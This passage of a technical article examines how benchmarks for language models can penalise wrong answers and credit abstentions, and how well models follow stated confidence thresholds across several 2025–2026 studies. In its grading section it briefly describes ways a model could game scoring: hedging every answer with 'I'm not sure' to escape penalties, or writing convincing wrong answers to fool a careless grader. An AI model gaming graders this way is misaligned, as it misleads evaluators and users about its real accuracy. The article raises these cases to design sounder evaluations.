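Multiple-choice tests also need a minimum penalty. As in human exams, abstaining on a four-option question is never the better choice if the penalty is below 1/3. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so its penalty would have to be above 1/9. MMLU-Pro and GPQA would also have to let the model abstain, which they currently don't.

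#### What counts as abstaining

"I don't know" is clearly an abstention, but a response can also be a vague answer, a request for clarification or a guess with a warning. "In the 1860s", for example, is a true but incomplete answer to the question of when the Suez Canal opened. Artificial Analysis has a separate grade for partial answers and counts them neither as right nor as hallucinated when it calculates the hallucination rate. Anthropic describes only three grades: correct, incorrect and abstention.

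The grader should treat any specific answer as an answer, even if it comes with a warning that it may be wrong. Suppose a model outputs "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1869". A lenient grader might count this as right if the date is correct and as an abstention if it isn't. The model would then gain 1 point for a right guess and lose nothing for a wrong one, which is the same as having no penalty. It could avoid every penalty by adding "I'm not sure" to all its answers. A response that lists two dates to get credit for one of them should also count as an answer.

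This rule has a drawback, since a warning can help a real user decide whether to check an answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining is deliberately simple, and that tests would be better if they also handled phrases such as "I would guess". To do this, test designers could ask the model for a probability, but they would then need a different scoring rule.

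Refusals and technical failures are best reported separately from abstentions due to uncertainty. If a model declines a chemistry question for safety reasons, that isn't evidence that it abstains when it is likely to be wrong.

#### Checking the grader

Open-ended answers come in many forms, so evaluators usually have another language model compare them with a reference answer. Kalai and colleagues note that these graders make mistakes even in mathematics, where they sometimes accept long wrong answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for its index in August 2026, scores rose slightly because grading became more robust, but the rankings stayed largely the same.

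A penalty makes each of these grading mistakes matter more. Marking a right answer wrong lowers the model's score by 1 + c points, because the model loses the point it earned and receives the penalty. At c = 9, a grader that does this to 1% of a model's answers lowers the model's average score by 0.1 points, compared with 0.01 on a test without a penalty.

The evaluator should therefore have people check a sample of the grades. If the model is accurate, few answers will be marked wrong, so people can often check all of them. They should also check some of the answers marked right, since a model that learns to write convincing wrong answers could earn points from a careless grader.

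#### Reporting several penalties

The most useful figures an evaluator can publish are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A reader can then calculate each model's score for any penalty and find the penalty at which one model overtakes another. Two models tie when the penalty equals the difference in their shares of right answers divided by the difference in their shares of wrong answers, as in the SimpleQA example.

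It also helps to show the scores at a few standard penalties beside the always-abstain score of 0. Kalai and colleagues used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 when they tested four models that were given the scoring rule for errors. For a model that isn't given the rule, scoring the same answers at several penalties shows which uses its normal level of caution is suited to. Testing whether the model can become more or less cautious on request takes a separate run for each penalty.

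### Noise under heavy penalties

A high penalty makes scores much less precise, because a few errors account for most of the result. Suppose a model answers 500 questions and gets 92% of them right. At c = 9, its average score on these questions is

0.92 − 0.08 × 9 = +0.20.

The gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1 + c points. If a is the accuracy on n answered questions, the standard error of the average, which measures how much it would typically vary between samples of questions, is

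(1 + c) × √(a(1 − a)/n).

For this model, the standard error is 10 × √(0.92 × 0.08/500), or about 0.12. The 95% range runs from about −0.04 to +0.44, so the model might still do better by abstaining every time. It made 40 errors, and ten more would have brought its score to 0. At c = 1, the same answers would average 0.84 with a standard error of only about 0.02.

Higher thresholds need far more questions. At c = 99, a model has to be right 99.2% of the time to average +0.20, or make only four errors in 500 answers. One more error would lower its average by 0.2, to zero. The standard error would be about 0.40, and reducing it to 0.10 would take almost 8,000 answers. AA-Omniscience now has 3,000 questions, and models abstain on some of them.

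Testing two models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because some of the luck in the choice of questions affects both equally. Kalai and colleagues used a paired test to compare the two models on SimpleQA. Evaluators can also ask each question several times to reduce the randomness in a model's responses, but this doesn't replace adding more questions.

### Wrong reference answers

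Adding questions to a test doesn't correct for errors in its answer key. Artificial Analysis corrected ambiguous or incorrect questions when it revised AA-Omniscience, but its methodology doesn't include the number corrected. If 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would get only 97% of the marks for accuracy, because the grader would count its other answers as errors.

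Being marked wrong on 3% of questions has a limited effect on a perfect model's score when the penalty is light. The model would average 0.94 points at c = 1 and 0.70 at c = 9. At c = 99, it would average 0.97 − 0.03 × 99 = −2, far below the zero it would get by abstaining on every question. A model that simply answers correctly can't meet a 99% threshold on this test, because it can be marked right at most 97% of the time.

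Errors in the answer key can push an imperfect model below its threshold at a lower penalty. The model that was right 92% of the time averaged +0.20 at c = 9. If the key marks 3% of the model's correct answers as wrong, its measured accuracy falls to about 89%, below the 90% threshold, and its average score drops to −0.08. The evaluator would conclude that the model should have abstained on every question, even though it was reliable enough to answer.

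A faulty answer key can also favor the less accurate model. If the reference answer repeats a mistake from a popular website, a model that has learned the same mistake gains a point, while one that answers correctly loses c points. At c = 99, a few such questions could decide the ranking.

Before setting a high threshold, evaluators should look for these errors by rechecking questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the key. Even if only 0.5% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model averages 0.5 points at c = 99 instead of 1.

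## Stating the threshold in the prompt

A prompt that omits the marking scheme doesn't specify how cautious a model should be. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring for errors and abstentions. Adding a rubric to a language model's prompt takes only a sentence or two, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting results on whether models act on it.

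### Ways to word the rule

A prompt can express the same threshold in several ways. These examples all set it at 75%.

| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Confidence target | Answer only if you are more than 75% sure. Otherwise reply "I don't know". |
| Point penalty | A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. |
| Credit for abstaining | A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. |
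| Combination | The points from either scheme, followed by the 75% target. |

A confidence target is the shortest way to state the threshold and needs no conversion, but it leaves out what is at stake. A point penalty includes this, but the model has to work out that losing 3 points for a wrong answer implies a threshold of 75%. If the prompt offers credit for abstaining, the threshold equals that credit.

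A prompt can state both the scoring rule and the confidence threshold it implies. For a penalty of 1, Kalai and colleagues suggest adding "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct" after the point values. When there is no penalty, they suggest asking for a best guess, which is useful because some models tend to abstain by default.

If a prompt states both a confidence target and a penalty for wrong answers, the two must match. The 2025 preprint by Kalai's group recommends stating both, but it pairs a 75% target with a 2-point penalty. These would give contradictory instructions to a model that is 70% sure, because it should abstain under the target but would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points on average by answering.

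A prompt can also permit abstaining without giving any number. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They asked models to reply "I don't know" if they truly didn't know. With the same instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70%, and Meta's small Llama 3 8B only 0.2%.

### The open-rubric experiment

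Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring would make it worthwhile for developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The method was a simple consistency check. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two responses agreed. The method kept the first response if they agreed and otherwise replaced it with "I don't know".

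The researchers first ran the test without mentioning the scoring. They then added a rubric that gave credit for abstaining, with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a threshold of 0, where abstaining is pointless, the check selected the better of the two responses instead.

The table gives the average points per question at the two lower penalties. The first figure in each cell is without the consistency check and the second is with it.

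| Model | Scoring hidden, c = 0 | Scoring hidden, c = 1 | Scoring stated, c = 0 | Scoring stated, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

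When the scoring was hidden, the check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28 to about 9 per 100 questions. When the scoring was stated, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties. Open rubrics therefore remove the conflict between reducing hallucinations and scoring well on the benchmark.

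The table also shows that, at c = 1, stating the rule without the check raised all four models' scores, by between 0.03 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Grok 4. This helped Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as running the check with the scoring hidden, but it helped the other two models less than the check did.

Models also became less cautious when the rubric favored answering. Judging from the figures, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when the scoring was hidden. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt included a rubric that gave no points for abstaining.

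The change was even larger for GPT-5-mini in a separate test. Its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% under the rubric with no penalty, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. That put it ahead of o4-mini, which scored 20.2% under the same rubric but had been more accurate when the scoring was hidden. But GPT-5-mini added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, so its earlier abstentions had been sensible for any user with a threshold above about 10%.

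#### Higher thresholds

In all cases but one, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by answering nothing. Their accuracy on the questions they answered was therefore below the rubric's thresholds of 75% and 90%.

Gemini 3 Pro needed the smallest improvement to score above zero. With the scoring hidden, it got about 71 questions right and 28 wrong per 100, which would average about −0.13 points at c = 3. Withholding five of those wrong answers, without losing any right ones, would have raised the average above zero. The model still did not score above zero when the rubric stated the threshold. By contrast, its hidden-scoring answers would average about +0.34 points at c = 3 with the consistency check, which compares two responses.

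The questions stayed the same, so the experiment is better evidence of how each model responds to the rubric than of how the four companies' models compare. The comparison between models isn't fair, because the researchers used each model's default settings and describe the experiment as stylized.

### Heavy penalties and few abstentions

Earlier models had responded much less to stated penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 and with no stated penalty. The prompts listed the points, offered "I don't know" as a response, and asked for an answer that maximized expected reward.

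On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, no model ever abstained at any penalty, though the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of c = 100, where the threshold is 99%, a model that answers everything averages 0.94 − 6 = −5.06 points per question if it gets 6% wrong, and about −35 if it gets 36% wrong.

Abstentions were also very rare on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. This is less clearly a mistake at the lower penalties, because the models got 85% to 96% of the problems right. A model with 96% accuracy gains by answering everything as long as the penalty is below 24. But at c = 100, it should abstain on any problem where it is even slightly uncertain.

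Stating the penalty had the clearest effect on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam on which the models' accuracy ranged from 24% to 74%. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of the questions with no stated penalty and 20.8% at c = 100. The abstention rate of DeepSeek's standard chat model rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models were right to abstain more, but they still abstained far too rarely for a 99% threshold on such hard questions.

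Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none, and they train models with penalties instead. One of their examples is weaker than it looks, because the model may have lost points for a defensible answer. DeepSeek-V3 faced a word problem about two people's salaries at c = 5. It noted that the problem was ambiguous, drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply, and then answered 99,076.92, which the grader marked wrong. That total is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, one from 40,000 to 56,000 and the other from 30,769 to 43,077.

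#### RiskEval

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced RiskEval, a similar test that also asks models how confident they are. The paper tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on GPQA, GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties up to 100. The prompt gave the points and listed "ABSTAIN" as a choice but did not state the threshold.

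As the penalty rose, the models' abstention rate and stated confidence hardly changed. Confidence should stay the same, since a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but the models should have abstained more often. On Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, well below the threshold of at least 91%, but it still answered most of the questions. Only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence.

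Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves. They divided the scores by 1 + c to make results at different penalties comparable. These are the scores for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Decisions matching stated confidence | Score from the model's decisions | Score from applying the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
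| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Applying the rule from outside the models recovered most of the lost points, but their stated confidence was too high for any of the ten to score above zero. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, so it would have answered many questions wrongly even if it had applied the rule perfectly to its own estimates.

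Ignoring stated confidence occasionally raised scores. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano was right more often than its average confidence of 81% suggested, and applying the threshold slightly lowered its score.

The researchers also tried a more explicit prompt, which asked models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. It made almost no difference.

### Gambling with and without a question

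These failures could mean that models can't work out when a bet is worth taking. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the question with a random bet. They told six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reward for each outcome and asked them either to choose one of four boxes at random or to decline. They measured how often the models declined across 100 versions of this prompt.

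In the most extreme version, a right choice earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models could gain nothing by choosing. They declined 93% to 99% of the time. With the same rewards on GPQA questions, the models declined only 6% to 42% of the time.

The researchers conclude that the models can reason about expected scores but fail to do so when they also have to answer a question and judge their confidence. Overconfidence may explain part of the gap, because if a model is certain of its answer, its expected loss from answering is zero. Its expected gain is also zero, so overconfidence can't make answering the better choice.

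The effect on ordinary scores was small. The table averages the six models' results, with 1 as the score for getting every question right.

| Questions and penalty | Threshold t | Scoring hidden | Scoring stated | Three separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, c = 8 | 89% | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| GPQA, c = 4 | 80% | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| MedQA, c = 8 | 89% | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| GPQA, c = 1/4 | 20% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

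For the last column, the researchers split the task into separate prompts. The model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer given the rewards. With this approach, models explicitly calculated the expected score much more often. Putting the same three steps into a single prompt gave no consistent improvement.

Without the calculation, models could also be too cautious. In one example at c = 8, a model was 95% confident in its answer but declined to give it because the possible loss was larger than the possible gain. The expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = +0.55.

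Separate steps lowered scores at light penalties, because models declined some questions on which even a blind guess would gain points on average. Wu and colleagues recommend leaving out the option to abstain in such cases. On GPQA at c = 8, the steps also helped two reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 averaged −1.68 points with the scoring hidden, −1.41 with it stated, and −0.23 with separate steps. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged −1.69, −1.74 and −0.52, respectively. Even with separate steps, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

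GPT-4o's results with separate steps suggest a further difficulty. It averaged −1.12 points on GPQA at c = 4 but −0.05 at c = 8. The same answers would score worse under the heavier penalty, so it must have declined far more often at c = 8. Many of its confidence estimates probably fell between the two thresholds, 80% and 89%. When estimates bunch together like this, a small change in the threshold can cause a large jump in abstentions, while larger changes elsewhere have no effect.

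### Credit for abstaining compared with a penalty

The I-CALM experiments varied the credit for abstaining separately from the penalty. Zong and colleagues stated the points in the prompt and asked for a confidence estimate. After each "I don't know", they also asked for a best guess, to see what the model would otherwise have answered. The table shows how many PopQA questions GPT-5 mini answered under each scheme. The thresholds follow from the general formula, with abstaining worth 0 where the prompt gave no credit for it.

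| Correct / wrong | Credit for "I don't know" | Threshold t | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | None | 0% | 87.8% |
| 1 / 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 76.7% |
| 1 / 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 76.4% |
| 1 / 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 73.5% |
| 1 / 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 73.7% |
| 1 / −1 | None | 50% | 84.8% |
| 1 / −1 | 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% |
| 1 / −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% |
| 1 / −1 | 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% |
| 1 / −1 | 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% |

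Adding a penalty of 1 without credit for abstaining reduced the share of questions answered by only 3 percentage points. Adding a credit of 0.2 for abstaining reduced it by 11 points without the penalty and by 16 points with it.

After that, the size of the credit barely mattered. With no penalty for errors, raising the threshold from 20% to 80% reduced the share answered by only 3 percentage points. GPT-5 mini also answered fewer questions at a threshold of 20% with credit than at 50% without it, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. The model seems to have responded mainly to whether abstaining earned credit, and hardly at all to the implied threshold. At the 90% threshold, 40% of its answers were wrong.

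The researchers also tried extreme point values. With 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of the answers that would have been wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 left that share almost unchanged at 47%, but raising the credit for abstaining to 40 increased it to 78%.

Zong and colleagues take this as evidence that the credit has the stronger effect, and for this model it clearly did. But the comparison isn't quite even, because a credit of 40 makes abstaining better than a correct answer, so the model should never answer, while a penalty of 100 still makes answering worthwhile when it is more than 99.4% sure. GPT-5 mini followed neither scheme properly. Even with the credit of 40, it answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

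Wording without any numbers had a larger effect than most changes to the point values. The full I-CALM prompt adds five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With a penalty of 1 and a credit of 0.4, adding these principles reduced the share of questions answered from 69% to 56%. Raising the credit from 0.2 to 0.8, which moves the threshold from 60% to 90%, reduced the share by only 4 percentage points.

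The prompt's instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model truly didn't know may have weakened the effect of the points. A model that is 60% sure of an answer has some idea of it, so this instruction suggests answering even when the points favor abstaining.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the threshold rose, while Mohamadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues emphasize how little abstention changed. But all three studies found negative scores at heavy penalties, so the models answered too often. It is still unclear why abstention changed noticeably in some models and hardly at all in others.

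Newer and larger models are part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and January 2025, and Mohamadi and colleagues tested models from 2024 to July 2025. The open-rubric experiment used four companies' leading models from late 2025 or shortly before, all of which reason at length before answering. RiskEval included several models of similar age, but many were smaller and cheaper versions.

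Age alone can't explain the results, because GPT-5-mini appears in three of the studies and behaved very differently in each. It abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions without any instruction and on almost none when the rubric called for guesses. On PopQA, it abstained on 12% to 35% of the questions in the table above. On Humanity's Last Exam, it usually answered regardless of the penalty. The studies also used different settings. Zong and colleagues used the lowest level of reasoning, which may have left the model little room to work out the threshold.

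The type of question probably matters more than its difficulty. SimpleQA and PopQA mostly ask for single facts, and a model may more easily notice that it can't recall a name than that a long argument contains a mistake. Difficulty seems to have some effect, since the models that never abstained on MedQA sometimes did on the harder GPQA. But Humanity's Last Exam is harder still, and the models in RiskEval rarely abstained on it.

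In all the studies that found a weak response, the prompt included abstaining as an option, so whether that option is included explains little here. Mohamadi and colleagues even listed "I don't know" as a fifth choice on MedQA, and no model ever picked it.

Other wording may have had more influence. The RiskEval prompt asked models to "provide your best answer," which discourages abstaining, and to state their confidence only afterward. That could explain why models expressed doubt but answered anyway, and it would fit the success of separate steps in the study by Wu and colleagues. However, the more explicit RiskEval prompt should have removed some of this pressure to answer, and it changed almost nothing.

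Having to convert a penalty into a threshold doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for the strongest models. In a small comparison by Kalai and colleagues, penalties worked about as well as the equivalent credit. The finding that credit works better comes mainly from GPT-5 mini and may not apply to larger models.

None of the studies tried every wording on the same models and questions. Running the RiskEval prompt on SimpleQA with the four models from the open-rubric experiment would separate the effect of the wording from that of the models and questions. Until someone does this, such a prompt is worth testing at two or more thresholds on one's own questions, because a prompt that makes a model more cautious at 75% may produce almost the same behaviour at 90%.

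### Users who never state a threshold

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely add a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues concede this and say it makes closed rubrics more realistic. A model could learn to be careful whenever a prompt mentions points and keep guessing in ordinary conversations, so a good score with an open rubric doesn't guarantee careful behaviour elsewhere.

A company that builds a medical or legal assistant can state the threshold in the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, so the user doesn't have to. The experiments with stated rules apply fairly directly to this case, although the company still has to choose the number and check that the model responds to it.

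A general chatbot has to judge the stakes from the question. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which Kalai and colleagues cite, rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. Real prompts also tend to describe risk in words. As Wu and colleagues point out, a doctor might mention a patient's other illnesses, which make a mistake more dangerous, without giving any score. Wu and colleagues leave open how well models turn such details into a threshold.

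Kalai and colleagues suggest that evaluators could test this ability with hidden scores that depend on the context, though they note that comparing different harms is difficult. UtilityBench is an attempt at such a test. Open rubrics avoid that difficulty by fixing the stakes in advance, so a model can't fail because it misjudged how much an error matters. The two kinds of test measure different abilities, and a developer of a general chatbot needs both tests.

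## Checking whether a model follows the threshold

A high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model follows the threshold in its prompt. If a model abstains on 90% of questions when the threshold is 75%, and also on 90% when it is 50%, the threshold isn't causing the abstentions. Something else in the prompt may be responsible, or the model may decline most questions whatever the prompt contains.

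A model complies with a stated threshold if it answers exactly those questions on which its confidence exceeds that threshold. Nobody can observe a model's confidence directly, so Moon tests for behavior that a compliant model could not produce.

### What compliance requires

According to Moon, following a threshold earns points only if abstaining is an available reply, the model compares the threshold with its chance of being right, and its estimate of that chance is usable. A model can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third, so each needs its own test.

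An evaluator can test whether a model treats abstaining as an option by asking the same questions with and without a prompt line that names the abstention reply. If the line greatly increases abstention, the low rate without it is weak evidence of how confident the model was.

To test whether the model responds to the threshold, the evaluator asks the same questions at several values of t. A model that follows the threshold never answers a question at a higher t after declining it at a lower one, so the share it answers never rises with t. If a model declines a question at t = 50% but answers it at t = 75%, no fixed level of confidence fits both decisions, because declining implies confidence of 50% or less and answering implies more than 75%. Passing this test doesn't prove compliance, because a model that always abstains also passes. A stricter test gives the model the probability that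 its answer is correct and checks whether it compares that number with t.

An evaluator can test the model's confidence estimates by looking at which questions it declines. A model that abstained on a random 30% of questions would be no more accurate on the rest than on the full set. Good abstentions are on questions the model would have got wrong, and the evaluator can identify those by making it answer every question in a separate run.

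### One line against a change of threshold

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The main comparison used 500 short factual questions. The prompt awarded t points for abstaining and told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t. A second version of the prompt added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

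The table shows how often the models abstained. The last three rows are larger or different models that Moon added as an exploratory check.

| Model | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | With the line, t = 0.5 | With the line, t = 0.75 | With the line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
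| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 54% | 59% | 88% | 89% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 36% | 37% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

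Phi-4's abstention rate rose only from 38% to 41%, though it could have risen much further. A model that already abstains on 93% of questions can't abstain much more, but that doesn't explain Phi-4's small increase.

Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, asking for a reply of a few words cut average abstention to 9%. A line that allowed "I don't know" but gave no threshold produced 55% abstention.

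#### Decisions that contradict each other

Moon also compared the decisions on each question at five thresholds from 50% to 99%, without the "I abstain" line. On average, a checkpoint's decisions were inconsistent with any fixed confidence on 13.5% of questions. The share was 40% for the final version of OLMo 3. It was below 9% for every checkpoint of the other three models, but they answered nearly every question, which left little room for inconsistency.

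Some of these contradictions have causes other than a failure to apply the rule. Stating a threshold might change a model's confidence, and some decisions are close enough to flip by chance. When Moon sampled five replies to the same prompt, the final OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45 of 100 questions. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often decisions change when the threshold stays the same.

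With the "I abstain" line, the average share of contradictory questions fell to 2%. That pattern would fit a model that followed the threshold but put its chance of being right below 50% on almost every question. At t = 0.5, the final OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, and it got 32% of those right when it had to answer. Such low estimates lose points, because better estimates of the 12 checkpoints' chances would have allowed them to answer 46% of the questions at that threshold with 71% accuracy.

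### Giving the model the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it can't tell how likely it is to be right. To rule this out, Moon gave each checkpoint a question, its own earlier answer, and a sentence stating the probability that the answer was correct. Moon then stated the rule and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should give the answer at t = 0.75 and abstain at t = 0.9. Moon used 50 questions and seven probabilities between 20% and 95%.

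The score compares the model's behavior at thresholds of t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. Raising the threshold should stop the model from giving answers with stated probabilities of 60% to 85% but make no difference at 20%, 40% or 95%. A model that follows the rule scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

On that measure, a model whose response is centred on the right thresholds could still score 0.22 or lower if it responded gradually enough. Moon therefore also estimated the stated probability at which each checkpoint was equally likely to answer or abstain. For a compliant model, this probability equals t.

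| Final version | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 40% | 55% | 62% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 11% | 7% | 5% |

OLMo 3 moved in the right direction but not far enough. At a threshold of 90%, it was still more likely than not to give an answer that the prompt described as 70% likely to be correct. Tulu 3 moved in the wrong direction, although its figures are extrapolations beyond the range Moon tested. OLMo 2 hardly responded to the supplied probability, so its figures have no clear meaning.

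The result is easiest to interpret for OLMo 3, whose decisions depended almost entirely on the number in the prompt. Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's decisions depended about equally on that number and on the model's own confidence in the answer, so low confidence could have affected them.

The average score improved to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers. The three Tulu 3 checkpoints improved from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. Wu and colleagues had similarly found that models declined random bets with bad odds but accepted those odds when a real question came with them.

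A model that does well with supplied probabilities may still make poor decisions in ordinary use. With supplied probabilities, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on a smaller set of 20 questions. But when these two models had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

### Which questions the models decline

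Methods must abstain equally often for a fair comparison of which questions they decline. Moon made this comparison using P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. If a checkpoint declined 300 questions, Moon compared them with the 300 that had the lowest P(True) and counted how many correct answers each method gave up.

For every 100 abstentions, the checkpoints gave up about 7 more correct answers than P(True) would have. This suggests their abstentions didn't fully reflect the useful information they had about their own accuracy. But the difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more, depending on the checkpoint. In two checks for answers that had changed between prompts, it shrank to about 1 in one and grew to 15 in the other. Moon also ranked the questions by asking the models beforehand whether they knew the answer. The checkpoints'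 own decisions did slightly better than this ranking on average, though the difference could have been chance. These results don't settle how well the models choose which questions to skip.

Comparing a model's decisions with its stated confidence can also be misleading, because a model that is far too confident can appear to follow the threshold while answering almost everything. The final Tulu 3 stated at least 90% confidence in 99% of its answers and answered almost every question, so at t = 0.75 its decisions matched its stated confidence 96% of the time. But its score of −0.48 implies that only about 62% of its answers were right.

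### How far Moon's results reach

Some of these findings depend on how the grader recognizes abstentions. Moon's main grader was a language model that judged the content of each reply, so a long reply that never settled on an answer could count as an abstention. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all abstentions without the extra line were such replies. A simpler grader that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence found almost none. With that grader, the share of contradictory questions was 32% to 54% for the OLMo 3 checkpoints and at most 2.3% for the others.

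The language-model grader matched carefully checked labels on 97% of a random sample of replies, compared with 84% for the simple grader. Under both graders, abstention didn't rise with t in the "I abstain" format, but the weak link between decisions and stated confidence disappeared under the simple grader. The test with supplied probabilities needed neither grader.

Grading can also produce a good score by accident. At t = 0.75, an unfinished version of SmolLM3 scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, because 99% of its replies hit the length limit and the grader counted many of them as abstentions. OLMo 2 32B's positive score of 0.33 was less of a grading artifact, but its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold and just happened to suit t = 0.75.

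The main limitation of Moon's study is its choice of models, since the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. Moon also used only short factual questions and tested only one basic wording of the rule at several thresholds. The study tested the paraphrases only at t = 0.75, so some of them might have made the models respond better to changes in the threshold.

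### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Results for larger models are more encouraging. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice with four options. They first measured confidence without letting the models abstain. Their main measure was the probability a model gave to its chosen option, adjusted on a separate set of questions to match the model's accuracy more closely. They then added a fifth option for abstaining and told the models to be careful.

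GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. When its earlier confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. The prompt gave no threshold, but GPT-4o behaved as if it had a soft one at about 77%. The equivalent threshold was 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

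#### Changing Gemma's internal state

A correlation doesn't show that confidence causes the decision, so Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity. They calculated the average difference in activity between 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma processed 500 other questions.

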